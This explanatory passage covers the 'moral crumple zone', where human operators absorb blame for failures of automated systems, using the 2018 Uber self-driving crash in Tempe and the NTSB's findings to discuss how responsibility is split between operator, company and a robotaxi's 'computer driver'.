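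Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator may similarly absorb the blame and protect the company that built the system. Winfield and colleagues cite Elish's study of accidents in aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars, in which operators took the blame for errors "not entirely in their control".

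The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 may be an example. According to BTW Media, an Uber test car detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The car kept reclassifying her and discarding its record of her earlier movements, and determined that she was in its path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds.

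The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators only as contributing factors. Visual Expert finds this ranking surprising, because the board itself accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems. The operator broke a clear rule and deserved some of the blame, but Uber had made safety depend on this kind of monitoring. A model with rules only for the car and the operator could not fault Uber for that, because it would contain no rule for the company to break.

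Koopman and Widen note that a driverless car has no operator to blame. Blame may instead fall on another road user, such as a driver who runs into a robotaxi that braked for no reason. That driver was probably following too closely, and would be held responsible every time under a rule about following distance. If a court could also find the "computer driver" negligent, it could ask why the robotaxi braked.
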